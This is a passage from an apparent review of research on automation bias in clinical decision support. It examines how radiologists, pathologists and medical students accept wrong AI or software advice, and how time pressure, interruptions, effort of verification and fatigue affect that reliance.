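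The changes in eye movements were small. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one area) per second with the AI, compared with 0.47 without it. Over a 25-second reading, that is a difference of less than one fixation. Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search, but such a small change seems unlikely to explain the loss of four or five cancers out of 14. Readers may also have looked at a tumour and judged it harmless because it had no mark. Some radiologists looked straight at the gorilla and did not report it, so looking at an abnormality does not ensure that a reader will report it.

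Another eye-tracking experiment shows how correct marks affect attention. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, and distinguished cancers from normal breasts better with AI than without. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that the 12 radiologists looked at the lesions for 5.4 seconds with the AI, up from 4.4, and looked less at the rest of the breast. This shift is useful if the software marks the right place, but if the cancer is somewhere else, it gets less attention than it would have without the software.

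Researchers had found much the same with older detection software. According to *The message matters*, people missed more cancers when such software failed to mark them than when they had no software at all. Wrong marks also led them to recall more healthy women, which did not happen with the readers in Taib's study. So experienced readers may not dismiss wrong marks from every product. A bare mark may be harder to dismiss than one with a low score beside it.

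Taib's study was a pilot with one vendor's software, and its readers had little experience of working with AI. The evidence that the AI does harm when it fails to flag an abnormality is stronger than the evidence that its false flags are harmless, because older research found both harmful.

### When the aid suggests a rating

In the best-known experiment on the subject, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard breast-imaging scale that guides the patient's next steps. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

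| Radiologists | Number | Average experience | Correct ratings, correct advice | Correct ratings, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and the years of experience from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

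The radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment has no unaided baseline, and the difference between the last two columns can't show how much harm the wrong advice did. They would have rated some of the 12 mammograms wrongly on their own, and correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the other column. A radiologist can also reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category.

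The radiologists were, however, poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones, which Guo and colleagues call a discrimination loss. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced group would have rated about 62% of the last 40 mammograms correctly and the very experienced group about 71%, while copying every suggestion would have scored 70%. The inexperienced radiologists disagreed with about a fifth of the correct suggestions, yet gave the right rating in only a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

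The researchers also simulated the system and chose its errors. A real product's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones. Another problem with all of these experiments is their high error rate. Advice was wrong in 30% of the test cases in Dratsch's study, 47% in Taib's and half in the flawed-advice arm of Qazi's. A product that erred so often would be hard to sell. Clinicians may defer more readily to an aid that is seldom wrong, as Challen and colleagues warned, though they would also have fewer wrong suggestions to accept.

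A more recent simulation, *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, compared AI advice given before and after the radiologist's own reading. Six breast radiologists at one centre read 200 mammograms, some with deliberately wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when the advice came first, the radiologists followed wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When it came after they had already read the mammogram correctly, they changed their answer to match the wrong advice (a negative consultation) in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%).

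The two rates of accepting wrong advice are surprisingly close. Making the radiologists in this simulation read first hardly improved on showing them the AI's answer straight away, although one would expect people to resist wrong advice better once they had committed to an answer. The radiologists kept about two-thirds of their first readings, and the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' reanalysis also mostly kept a correct first judgement. Six radiologists are too few to conclude that the order doesn't matter. Heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI's answer roughly halved both rates.

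### What experience protects against

Very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the advice was wrong. The advantage was clearest when the suggested category was too high. The study scored how much incorrect suggestions raised radiologists' ratings, and the average score was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

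*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern in brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery, with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported a false finding, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable when reading alone but only 23.3% when using the AI. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings.

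The false findings included normal variations in anatomy, such as an artery that widens where a small branch leaves it. An expert has seen many of these and can recognise one when the software flags it.

A missing flag gives experts no such prompt. They can find the error only by searching the whole image as if the software were not there, and their skill at judging suspicious spots doesn't help with a spot they never consider. This would explain why Taib's readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, handled the false flags well but still missed so many of the cancers the software had missed. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna who wrote an editorial on the study, drew the same contrast, according to Hall. The explanation also fits a finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, that people defer more when an output is harder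 to check independently.

Taib and colleagues did not compare their readers with novices, so experience may still give some protection against missed findings, but it did not give these readers enough. The evidence on experts is also thin. Dratsch's very experienced group had five members, and the aneurysm study had only nine readers across all three levels of experience.

Clinicians can assess a case correctly and still follow wrong advice about what to do next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents assessed breast images and received risk estimates, some of them wrong. The wrong estimates did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the residents' BI-RADS categories. But in 19.4% of the cases where a resident had picked the correct category, the resident changed the patient's plan to follow the AI's wrong estimate.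 The opposite combination, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in 4.3%. A hospital that audited only the categories would conclude that the AI had little influence and miss its effect on some patients' care.

In Qazi's trial, doctors still accepted some wrong advice after 20 hours of training in AI. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

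### What correct advice gives back

The same readiness to follow an aid helps when the aid is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, while incorrect support lowered accuracy below the unaided level. Probability can rise tenfold only if at most a tenth of decisions were accurate to begin with, so the figure probably refers to odds, which would still be a large gain.

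Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, asked 185 medical students to rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using an ordinary chatbot whose output nobody had deliberately corrupted. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, and the students who were weakest at the start gained most. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. Students could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds without knowing whether it had made them more accurate.

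A rough calculation for screening compares the two effects. Suppose 100 women have breast cancer and the software marks 90 of the tumours. If readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the other ten, as Taib's readers did, they miss about three cancers that they would have found alone. For a net benefit, the software must help them find more than three extra cancers among the 90 it marked. If it marks only 80, they miss about six and must find more than six extra among those 80. A good product can probably achieve this. In the eye-tracking study with 150 mammograms, sensitivity rose from 81.7% unaided to 87.2% with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but it already accounts for any cancers the software missed.

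Large trials give similar results. Sánchez summarises MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised more than 100,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. If readers had missed many cancers because the software hadn't marked them, more cancers should have been diagnosed before the next screening round. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so there is no sign that readers missed enough cancers in this way to cancel the benefit.

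However, software can increase the total number of cancers found even when clinicians accept its wrong advice. The women who benefit are mostly those whose cancer the software marked, while the women harmed are those who depended on the reader to find a cancer it missed.

### How much time the readers had

None of these experiments set out to make anyone rush, but they did not all allow unlimited time.

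| Study | Limit | Time taken per case |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 75 minutes for six cases | At most 12.5 minutes on average |
| 2024 language-model trial | 60 minutes for up to six cases | 8.7 minutes with the model, 9.4 without |
| Taib and colleagues | Apparently none | Median of 25 to 34 seconds, depending on the number of marks |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Apparently none | Recorded, and falling during the session |
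| Eye-tracking study with 150 mammograms | Apparently none | 29.4 seconds unaided, 30.8 with AI |

Doctors in Qazi's trial had a limit of 12.5 minutes per case, about three minutes more than doctors in the 2024 trial used. Time pressure may still explain some of the deference in Qazi's trial, but the researchers did not test this by varying the limit.

The mammogram readers apparently could have taken longer, but they spent only about half a minute per case, presumably because that is how people learn to read screening images. In Dratsch's study, the readings became shorter as the session went on, which could be explained by practice with the task or by growing trust in the suggestions. Either way, readers who had time to check the advice did not necessarily use it.

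Checking marks also takes time. In Taib's study, the median reading took 25 seconds when the software showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more. Taib and colleagues would like vendors to reduce missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks, but they warn against doing so by adding marks. More sensitive software usually produces more false marks, and each one takes time the reader could have spent on the rest of the image.

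## What happens when there is less time per case

Researchers have to vary the time per case, while keeping the cases and the aid the same, to measure how much more often people accept wrong advice under time pressure. Few have done this with clinicians. More have tested novices on luggage X-rays or online volunteers on puzzles, and the results of those studies conflict.

### How a shorter look can give the aid more weight

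Suppose a pathologist has to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells, and an AI's estimate of 60% appears beside the image. With only a few seconds, she examines less of the tissue, so she has less evidence for her own estimate. She may also skip checking whether the AI labelled the cells correctly. If she starts from 60% and adjusts it as she looks, she may run out of time before she has adjusted it enough. Any of these can leave her answer closer to 60% than it would have been after a longer look.

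Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how much of an image people examine when they are rushed. They showed 45 novices X-rays of bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Each image appeared in full for a fifth of a second and then turned grey, and participants moved a small window across it with the mouse to see what was underneath. One group had ten seconds per bag and the other had five. In half the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated in advance whether the bag held a threat.

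On bags without a weapon, the hurried group uncovered less of the image before deciding. Having the aid also led people to stop searching these bags sooner. Time pressure raised the share of missed weapons by 9.4 percentage points and the share of false alarms by 4.0. Some of the extra misses may be bags on which time ran out, because the experimenters counted a missing answer as "no threat".

The hurried group also searched more selectively. Most weapons appeared in the same quarter of the image, and people with five seconds were 4.8 points less accurate when the weapon was somewhere else. People with ten seconds were equally accurate in both cases. Searching the likely places first is sensible when time is short, but it makes a finding in an unusual place easier to miss. On a medical image, a hurried reader may well use an aid's marks to decide which places are likely.

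Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, found signs that people skipped verification when searching for letters in a simulated medical image. Participants searched less when they were short of time, and also when they had a highly reliable aid. Time pressure made them worse at telling whether a letter was there when they worked without the aid, but did no measurable harm when they had it, apparently because they followed its advice without checking it thoroughly. However much time they had, people using the aid did worse than the aid alone, evidently because they still overruled it in some cases, which on balance made them less accurate.

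The pathologist who starts from 60% and stops correcting too soon shows anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay too close to the first figure a person sees. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), which studies anchoring on AI advice, cites earlier experiments in which time pressure and mental load contributed to anchoring. It also cites a model by Lieder and colleagues in which stopping early is rational because, at some point, further correction improves accuracy too little to justify the time it takes. If the model is right, an anchored estimate is not in itself a sign of poor reasoning.

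Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure strengthens anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people predicting students' performance stayed closer to the AI's figure when they had less time, and another in which time pressure did not significantly affect how shoppers judged prices.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

The closest test with clinicians is the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues that produced the 7% rate of negative consultations. The 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated tumour-cell percentages in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. More than half had over 15 years' experience. In each round, they assessed ten of the images under a 10-second countdown, after which the screen restricted what they could do. Pathologists normally make these estimates quickly and by eye, so a 10-second limit is less artificial here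 than it would be for a CT scan.

The researchers used a working AI and did not plant any errors. They had trained it on images from only one of the three collections in the experiment. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
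| Normalised reliance on the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those consultations (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Participants relied on the AI more under the countdown, and the difference was statistically significant. But the AI led them to abandon a correct answer exactly as often with the countdown as without it.

Both results can be true because Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. They used 25% because direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells to be reliable. If a pathologist wrongly puts a sample above that threshold, the laboratory may run a test that misses a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

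Suppose the true figure is 20%, the pathologist's first estimate is 22%, and the AI says 60%. If she moves to 30%, that counts as one negative consultation, with an error of 10 points. If haste makes her move to 50% instead, the count is the same but the error is 30 points. On another image, the true figure and her first estimate might both be 50%, and the AI's figure 85%. She could then move to 75% without adding to the count, because both of her answers are above the threshold.

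The equal counts are also weak evidence that time pressure makes no difference. Even if all 560 assessments were independent, the data would be compatible with a rise or fall of about four percentage points in the rate of negative consultations, which is large compared with a rate of 7%. Time pressure may also have left fewer correct first judgements to overturn, in which case 19 negative consultations would be a larger share of the cases in which the AI could have misled someone.

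The errors of 27.8 and 19.4 points suggest more clearly that haste made the damage worse, but this comparison is only descriptive. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), the first report of the experiment, also gives a descriptive comparison of reliance within the negative consultations, which was 0.65 with the countdown and 0.58 without it. The researchers did not test either difference for significance because the few remaining cases did not consistently meet the assumptions of their tests.

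The difference in error is 8.4 points, but a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points in the opposite direction to about 21 points. This interval is too narrow, because it treats the 38 cases as independent when some must share a pathologist or an image. The comparison also includes only cases that ended in a wrong answer, and how wrong the answer was depends partly on how wrong the AI was. If a few more of the AI's worst errors happened to fall among the 19 hurried cases, that alone could produce much of the difference.

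Negative consultations leave out cases where the pathologist was already wrong and the AI's error matched hers. She then has little reason to look again, especially if time is short. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of confirmation bias using the same estimation task, again with half the assessments made under time stress.

### Was the extra reliance a mistake?

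Rosbach and colleagues interpret the higher reliance under the countdown as a stronger bias. But the pathologists' unaided estimates also became less accurate under the countdown, which gave them a good reason to rely on the AI more.

The formula for the best weight on an aid gives a rough estimate of how much more the pathologists should have relied on the AI under the countdown. Suppose 0.48 was the right weight without the countdown. If the pathologists' own error then grows from 13.6 to 15.3 points and the AI's stays the same, the best weight rises to 0.54, which matches their actual reliance. The closeness of the match is partly luck, since all of these figures are uncertain and the two sets of errors are probably correlated. Still, a sensible person would have increased their reliance by roughly this much, so the increase isn't evidence of bias on its own.

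Some of the rise may come from inconsistency rather than reliance, because the normalised measure also picks up a pathologist's ordinary variation between two readings of the same image. Suppose she first says 40%, and the AI then says 80%. If she ignores the AI and says 46% on her second reading, she scores 0.15. If being rushed makes her less consistent and she says 52% instead, she scores 0.30, even though she still ignored the AI.

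Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression, in which time pressure raised the weight on the AI from 0.41 to 0.48 and lowered the weight on the pathologist's own estimate from 0.57 to 0.50. The regression doesn't remove the problem, because if hurried first estimates are noisier, they predict the final estimates less well, and this can raise the AI's fitted weight even if pathologists don't rely on it more.

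Accuracy fell less under the countdown when pathologists used the AI. With the AI, their average error was 12.2 under the countdown and 11.7 without it, both lower than the 13.6 for pathologists working alone without the countdown. The AI reduced the average error by 3.1 points under the countdown and 1.8 points without it, but the difference between these reductions was not significant. The evidence that the countdown worsened unaided estimates is also weak, because the effect was significant only in a one-sided test. Everyone used the AI in the second round, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

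The AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average, but it did not improve decisions about which samples to test. Changes that crossed the 25% line did more harm than good, with 38 negative consultations and 29 positive ones.

Time pressure would be more worrying if it made pathologists less able to tell good advice from bad. They had some of this ability, since the regression weight on the AI's figure was 0.74 when that figure was closer to the truth than their own first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. A countdown that brought these two weights closer together would do harm even if the average weight stayed the same. Comparing the two weights with and without the countdown would therefore be a better test of the danger than comparing average reliance.

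### Experiments that disagree

Outside medicine, Stephen Rice and colleagues reported in *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008) that people depended more on automation when under time pressure. Rice, Keller and colleagues reported the same effect in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009) among people looking for targets in a simulated drone task. The extra dependence improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

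Time pressure can improve performance because people with plenty of time may ignore a good aid. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), people in an earlier experiment who had enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. When they were rushed, they followed its advice and did as well or better. The follow-up found a smaller benefit for targets that were easy to find, presumably because people could spot those without help.

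Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey as evidence of the opposite effect, less reliance when time is short. In the 2021 luggage experiment, Rieger and colleagues found no sign that time pressure increased or decreased reliance. They point out that the earlier studies with drones and similar tasks used much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. Their own aid was only moderately reliable, and the task was not very hard. Participants were right 88.3% of the time without the aid and 86.3% with it, so Rieger and colleagues consider it sensible that participants did not depend on it too much.

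That seems true of the participants who had ten seconds, but not of those who had five. On a standard measure of how well someone distinguishes bags with weapons from bags without, the aid alone scored 2.59. The ten-second group scored 2.81 and had little reason to defer to it. The five-second group scored 1.96 and would probably have done better by following the aid more often. Rosbach's pathologists increased their reliance on the AI by about as much as their own decline justified, but these novices did not adjust when they should have. Time pressure can therefore leave people relying on an aid too little even if they use it the same way as before.

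### Which answer comes first

The disagreement may depend partly on whether people see the advice before or after forming their own answer. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested both orders in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. In their main experiment, 316 online volunteers spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for imaginary aliens, using a set of rules for each one. The AI recommended the best medicine in about 60% of the puzzles, an acceptable but second-best one in 20%, and a wrong one in 20%. Some volunteers had on-screen timers, including one with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle.

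| | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Poor advice followed, no timer | Poor advice followed, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI shown with the puzzle | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| AI shown after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Poor advice here means a wrong or second-best recommendation, and a second-best answer scores half a point for accuracy.

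When volunteers saw the AI's recommendation from the start, the timers raised the share of poor advice they followed from 41% to 59%. But their accuracy fell by only three points, compared with fifteen for volunteers without the AI, so having the AI still prevented most of the loss from hurrying. Copying the AI's recommendation every time would have scored about 70%. Even the hurried volunteers did better than that, though by a smaller margin than the unhurried ones.

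Under time pressure, volunteers who had to answer before seeing the advice followed poor advice less often, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. The timers increased their reliance on advice only marginally. Anchoring would explain this, because people who have already answered start from their own answer and stay close to it if they run out of time to reconsider.

Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues that fits this explanation. All participants answered before they saw the AI's advice, and the researchers separately shortened the time to study the case and the time to reconsider after seeing the advice. Less study time did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, and less time to reconsider usually reduced it. A hurried person may therefore tend to keep whichever answer is in place when time runs out, whether it is her own or the aid's. This can't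 be the whole explanation, though, because the luggage screeners saw the aid's advice first and did not rely on it more when they were rushed.

Volunteers who followed a lot of poor advice in the first ten minutes generally also did so in the last ten. The half who relied less on the AI did better than both the AI alone and people working without it, even under time pressure. The half who relied on it more did not significantly outperform the AI when they were rushed.

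An earlier experiment by the same team suggests that time pressure can affect people even after it ends. In that experiment, 159 volunteers alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. When poor advice appeared with the puzzle, they followed it 56% of the time with timers and 51% without, which was not a significant difference. But volunteers who began without timers were slower in that first shift than in their later untimed shift, which followed a timed one. They may have become used to working fast, or they may just have got better at the puzzles.

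If the haste was habit, a radiologist might keep reading quickly for a while after a rush ends. In Rosbach's experiment, each pathologist worked both with and without the countdown, and some began with it. If those who began with it kept hurrying after it was removed, the experiment would understate the effect of time pressure.

The puzzles were very different from hospital work. The volunteers needed no medical knowledge, and each recommendation came with a reason they could check against the rules on the screen. A radiologist who sees a suspicion score beside a shadow has no such rules, so she would probably take longer to verify the score and be more likely to give up.

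### A countdown and a list of waiting cases

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists are usually short of time because many samples are waiting, and seldom because each sample has a time limit. The difference affects what a hurried person can do and what she gains by doing it.

A countdown gives every case the same amount of time, so the reader can't save a few seconds on an easy image and spend them on a hard one. A doctor who has two hours to read 60 films, with no countdown on each, has an average of two minutes per film but can divide the time as she likes. If she reads 50 of them in a minute each, she has seven minutes for each of the other ten.

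This freedom makes a long list less dangerous than a countdown if she spends the extra minutes on the films the aid gets wrong, but she doesn't know which those are. If she uses the aid's flags to choose the ten, any patient whose disease the aid has missed gets the one-minute reading.

A countdown also gives readers less reason to skip checking than a list of patients does. Under a countdown, a reader who finishes early gains little, so she may as well use the remaining seconds to look again. With a list of patients, every minute she spends on verification delays the next patient or keeps her at work later, so she has a reason to stop when an aid offers a plausible answer after ten seconds. Experiments with countdowns may therefore understate how often busy clinicians skip verification. They may also overstate how badly clinicians do on cases that look difficult, since in practice a doctor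 can usually slow down for those.

Swaroop's set-up is more like a list. When the 60 seconds ran out, the clock turned red and kept counting, but the volunteer could continue. The instructions were to treat as many aliens as possible, and the best performer in each group won three dollars. But the session ended after 20 minutes and the untreated aliens disappeared, whereas unread cases in a hospital are still there at the end of the shift.

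Neither kind of experiment includes the patient's history. Rosbach's pathologists saw a piece of tissue with no clinical background, and the alien puzzles showed everything relevant on one screen. So neither can measure what is lost when a doctor with a long list of cases saves time by not opening last year's scan or the referral letter.

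## Interruptions, parallel tasks and fatigue

A doctor who has enough time for each case may still be distracted or tired. Challen and colleagues expect doctors in either condition to catch fewer of an aid's errors. Experiments support the claim about distraction, with some complications. Much less evidence supports the claim about tiredness, and some evidence is against it.

### Watching a reliable system while doing something else

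In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) put 40 people in a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. Over four 30-minute sessions, the routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the rest.

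After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Some of the constant systems were consistently poor, so high reliability alone probably doesn't explain the effect. People have more reason to keep checking a system if its performance sometimes drops. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

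The usual explanation is that steering draws attention away from the automated task, because steering needs a response every few seconds and the automated task seems to run itself. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), gives attention the central role and reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and doesn't go away with simple practice.

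Diagnostic software is closer to the constant condition, since a department may run the same version for months. But a radiologist at least has to open each film, while the pilots in the simulation could ignore the gauges entirely.

Automation bias also occurs when people have a single task, though results like these led many researchers to think it occurs only when they have several. Lyell and Coiera (2017) found it in both cases in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review of 40 studies, six of them in health care. The radiologists in Dratsch's study showed it when their only task was to rate mammograms.

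### The effort of checking

The single tasks in which Lyell and Coiera found automation bias typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the aid's output was hard to check. Lyell and Coiera call this difficulty verification complexity. It depends on how much information a person has to find, hold in mind and compare to tell whether the output is right.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo that compared two versions of a monitoring task. In the easier version, people monitored gauges with the danger zone marked on the dial. In the harder one, they saw raw numbers and had to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading. They did worse with the raw numbers.

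Two outputs of the same diagnostic aid can take different amounts of effort to check. A clinician can check a box around a rib at a glance, but has to search the whole film to check an output with no box. Checking a language model's list of possible diagnoses could mean reading a week of notes, even though the list may look easy to check.

These demands seem to add up across tasks, so a doctor with one output that is hard to check may be as stretched as a colleague with three that are easy to check. A count of tasks or interruptions is therefore a poor guide to how much checking a clinician can manage. This is plausible, but the evidence is patchy. Lyell and Coiera found large discrepancies in how studies reported automation bias, and few studies had tested for it against a control condition.

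### Interruptions that made no difference

David Lyell, Farah Magrabi, Enrico Coiera and colleagues then tested interruptions and complexity directly, in the prescribing experiment that produced the omission error figures given earlier. For each of nine written cases, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree entered a list of medicines into a simulated prescribing system. Every list contained one medicine that was dangerous for the patient.

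The students had no alert software in a third of the cases and got a correct alert in another third. In the rest, the software missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. Simple cases had three medicines and three other facts about the patient, such as allergies or test results, while complex cases had eight medicines and nine other facts. In some of the simple cases, the system interrupted students while they were looking at drug information and made them work out a dose, which meant finding and remembering three pieces of information.

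| | Dangerous medicine missed, no software | Dangerous medicine missed, correct alert | Dangerous medicine missed, faulty software | Safe medicine left out after false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple case | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Simple case, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| Complex case | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 64.2% |

Interruptions did not make the students more likely to follow faulty software. The students missed the dangerous medicine equally often with and without an interruption. They followed false alerts somewhat less often when interrupted, though that difference was not statistically significant. Complexity made no significant difference either. An earlier prescribing experiment, *Errors and electronic prescribing* (Magrabi, Li and colleagues, 2010), also did not detect an effect of interruptions on errors.

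It is unclear how far this result should reassure a hospital. Each case had only one interruption, which came during a check the student had already begun. Half-finished orders stayed on the screen, so she could see where she had left off, and she had as long as she liked to resume. A call about a deteriorating patient on another ward is a different kind of interruption. The sample is also too small to rule out a moderate effect. A rough calculation that treats the two sets of answers as independent gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way for the missed medicines.

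The test of complexity was even weaker. Students without software missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines in simple cases and barely more in complex ones. If the extra medicines and facts didn't make the task harder to get right, comparing the two kinds of case was a poor test of how difficulty affects reliance on the software.

### What the students looked up

The prescribing system included a drug reference with the information needed to spot every error, and it logged which pages the students opened and for how long. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used the log to measure how much the students checked, excluding the interrupted cases.

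Students who opened the reference spent 34% of their time in it when they had no alert software, 27% when the software was faulty and 18% when it was correct. Fewer of them opened the page for the dangerous medicine with faulty software than with none, and those who did not open it were more likely to miss the error. So the software replaced some of their own checking, which the error rates alone could only suggest.

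Complexity affected checking but not errors. Students spent 33.6% of their time on simple cases looking at the reference, compared with 19.5% on complex cases. Given the median time per case, that is about 55 seconds of checking for the three medicines in a simple case and 63 seconds for the eight in a complex one, or roughly 18 and 8 seconds per medicine. These times are approximate because they mix medians with averages, and the viewing times come only from cases in which students used the reference. Still, students seem to have been prepared to do a fairly fixed amount of checking, which they spread more thinly when there was more to check, even though nobody was hurrying them.

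Opening the right page often did not prevent the error. Of the students who opened the page on the dangerous medicine, 35% still prescribed it when they had no software, and 46% did so when faulty software had given no alert. Among those who read the page on a medicine with a false alert, 45.9% still left the medicine out. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". A hospital that logged only whether clinicians had opened the source data would count all of these decisions as verified.

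### Low mental load as a warning sign

In a 2018 analysis of the same experiment, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera found that students who missed dangerous medicines had significantly lower mental load than students who didn't. If overload caused automation bias, their load should have been higher. Load did not differ between students who were misled by false alerts and those who weren't. The measure could detect differences in load, since it showed that complex cases demanded more mental effort than simple ones.

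The researchers think the students who made omission errors put less effort into the task. People prefer quick, adequate thinking to slow, accurate thinking, and it is quick to treat the absence of an alert as the answer. But the load figures come from students who had already decided how much to check, and a student who takes the lack of an alert as proof of safety has less to do. Low load may be as much a result of not checking as a sign of an inclination not to check.

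This complicates Lyell and Coiera's earlier suggestion that reducing mental load might reduce automation bias. Making the whole job feel easier might not help, but it might well help to make the check itself easier, for example by showing the relevant line of the drug reference beside the prescription.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* summarises a study by Ong and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. Clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With it, they felt less mental burden and more confidence, even in cases where they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. Clinicians may therefore report that an aid has lightened their work, but this is not evidence that they are still checking its advice.

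### Tiredness within a reading session

Researchers separately study at least three forms of fatigue: decline within one sitting, decline over a working day, and the effects of lost sleep. Each could make a doctor worse at reading a case alone, and each could also make her more willing to accept an aid's advice. A doctor might experience one of these two effects without the other, though authors often don't distinguish them.

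People watching for rare signals notice fewer of them as time goes on, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Breast screening seems likely to suffer from it, since readers work through batches of mammograms in which very few women have cancer. In England, two people read each mammogram independently. If both go through the batch in the same order, they will be least alert when reading the same women's mammograms.

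*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of a simple remedy. The two readers worked through some batches in the same order and others in different orders, so that their vigilance would dip on different women's mammograms. AuntMinnie's *What's the sweet spot for batch reading mammograms?* reports that the trial included 46 screening centres, 360 readers and 1.2 million mammograms over a year.

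Changing the order made no difference to cancer detection. According to HealthManagement (2016), 4.14% of women in one group and 4.17% in the other were recalled for further tests, and the two readers disagreed in 3.43% and 3.48% of cases. The change did not help because readers found cancers at the same rate late in a batch as early on.

Individual readers even seemed to improve over the course of about 40 mammograms, recalling fewer women without finding fewer cancers, as NIHR Evidence's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time* reports. The evidence for this improvement came from an exploratory analysis after the main one, as The ASCO Post notes, so it is less secure than the result on reading order.

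Forty mammograms take about 20 minutes at the half-minute pace of Taib's readers, which is when monitoring broke down in the flight simulation. Screening readers may hold up better because every mammogram requires a decision, whereas a person watching an automated routine can go a long time without doing anything. If that is the reason, an aid that leaves readers little to do but confirm its output could make their work more like monitoring and lead to the same breakdown. Taylor-Phillips's trial did not test this, because it studied reading order rather than reliance on an aid.

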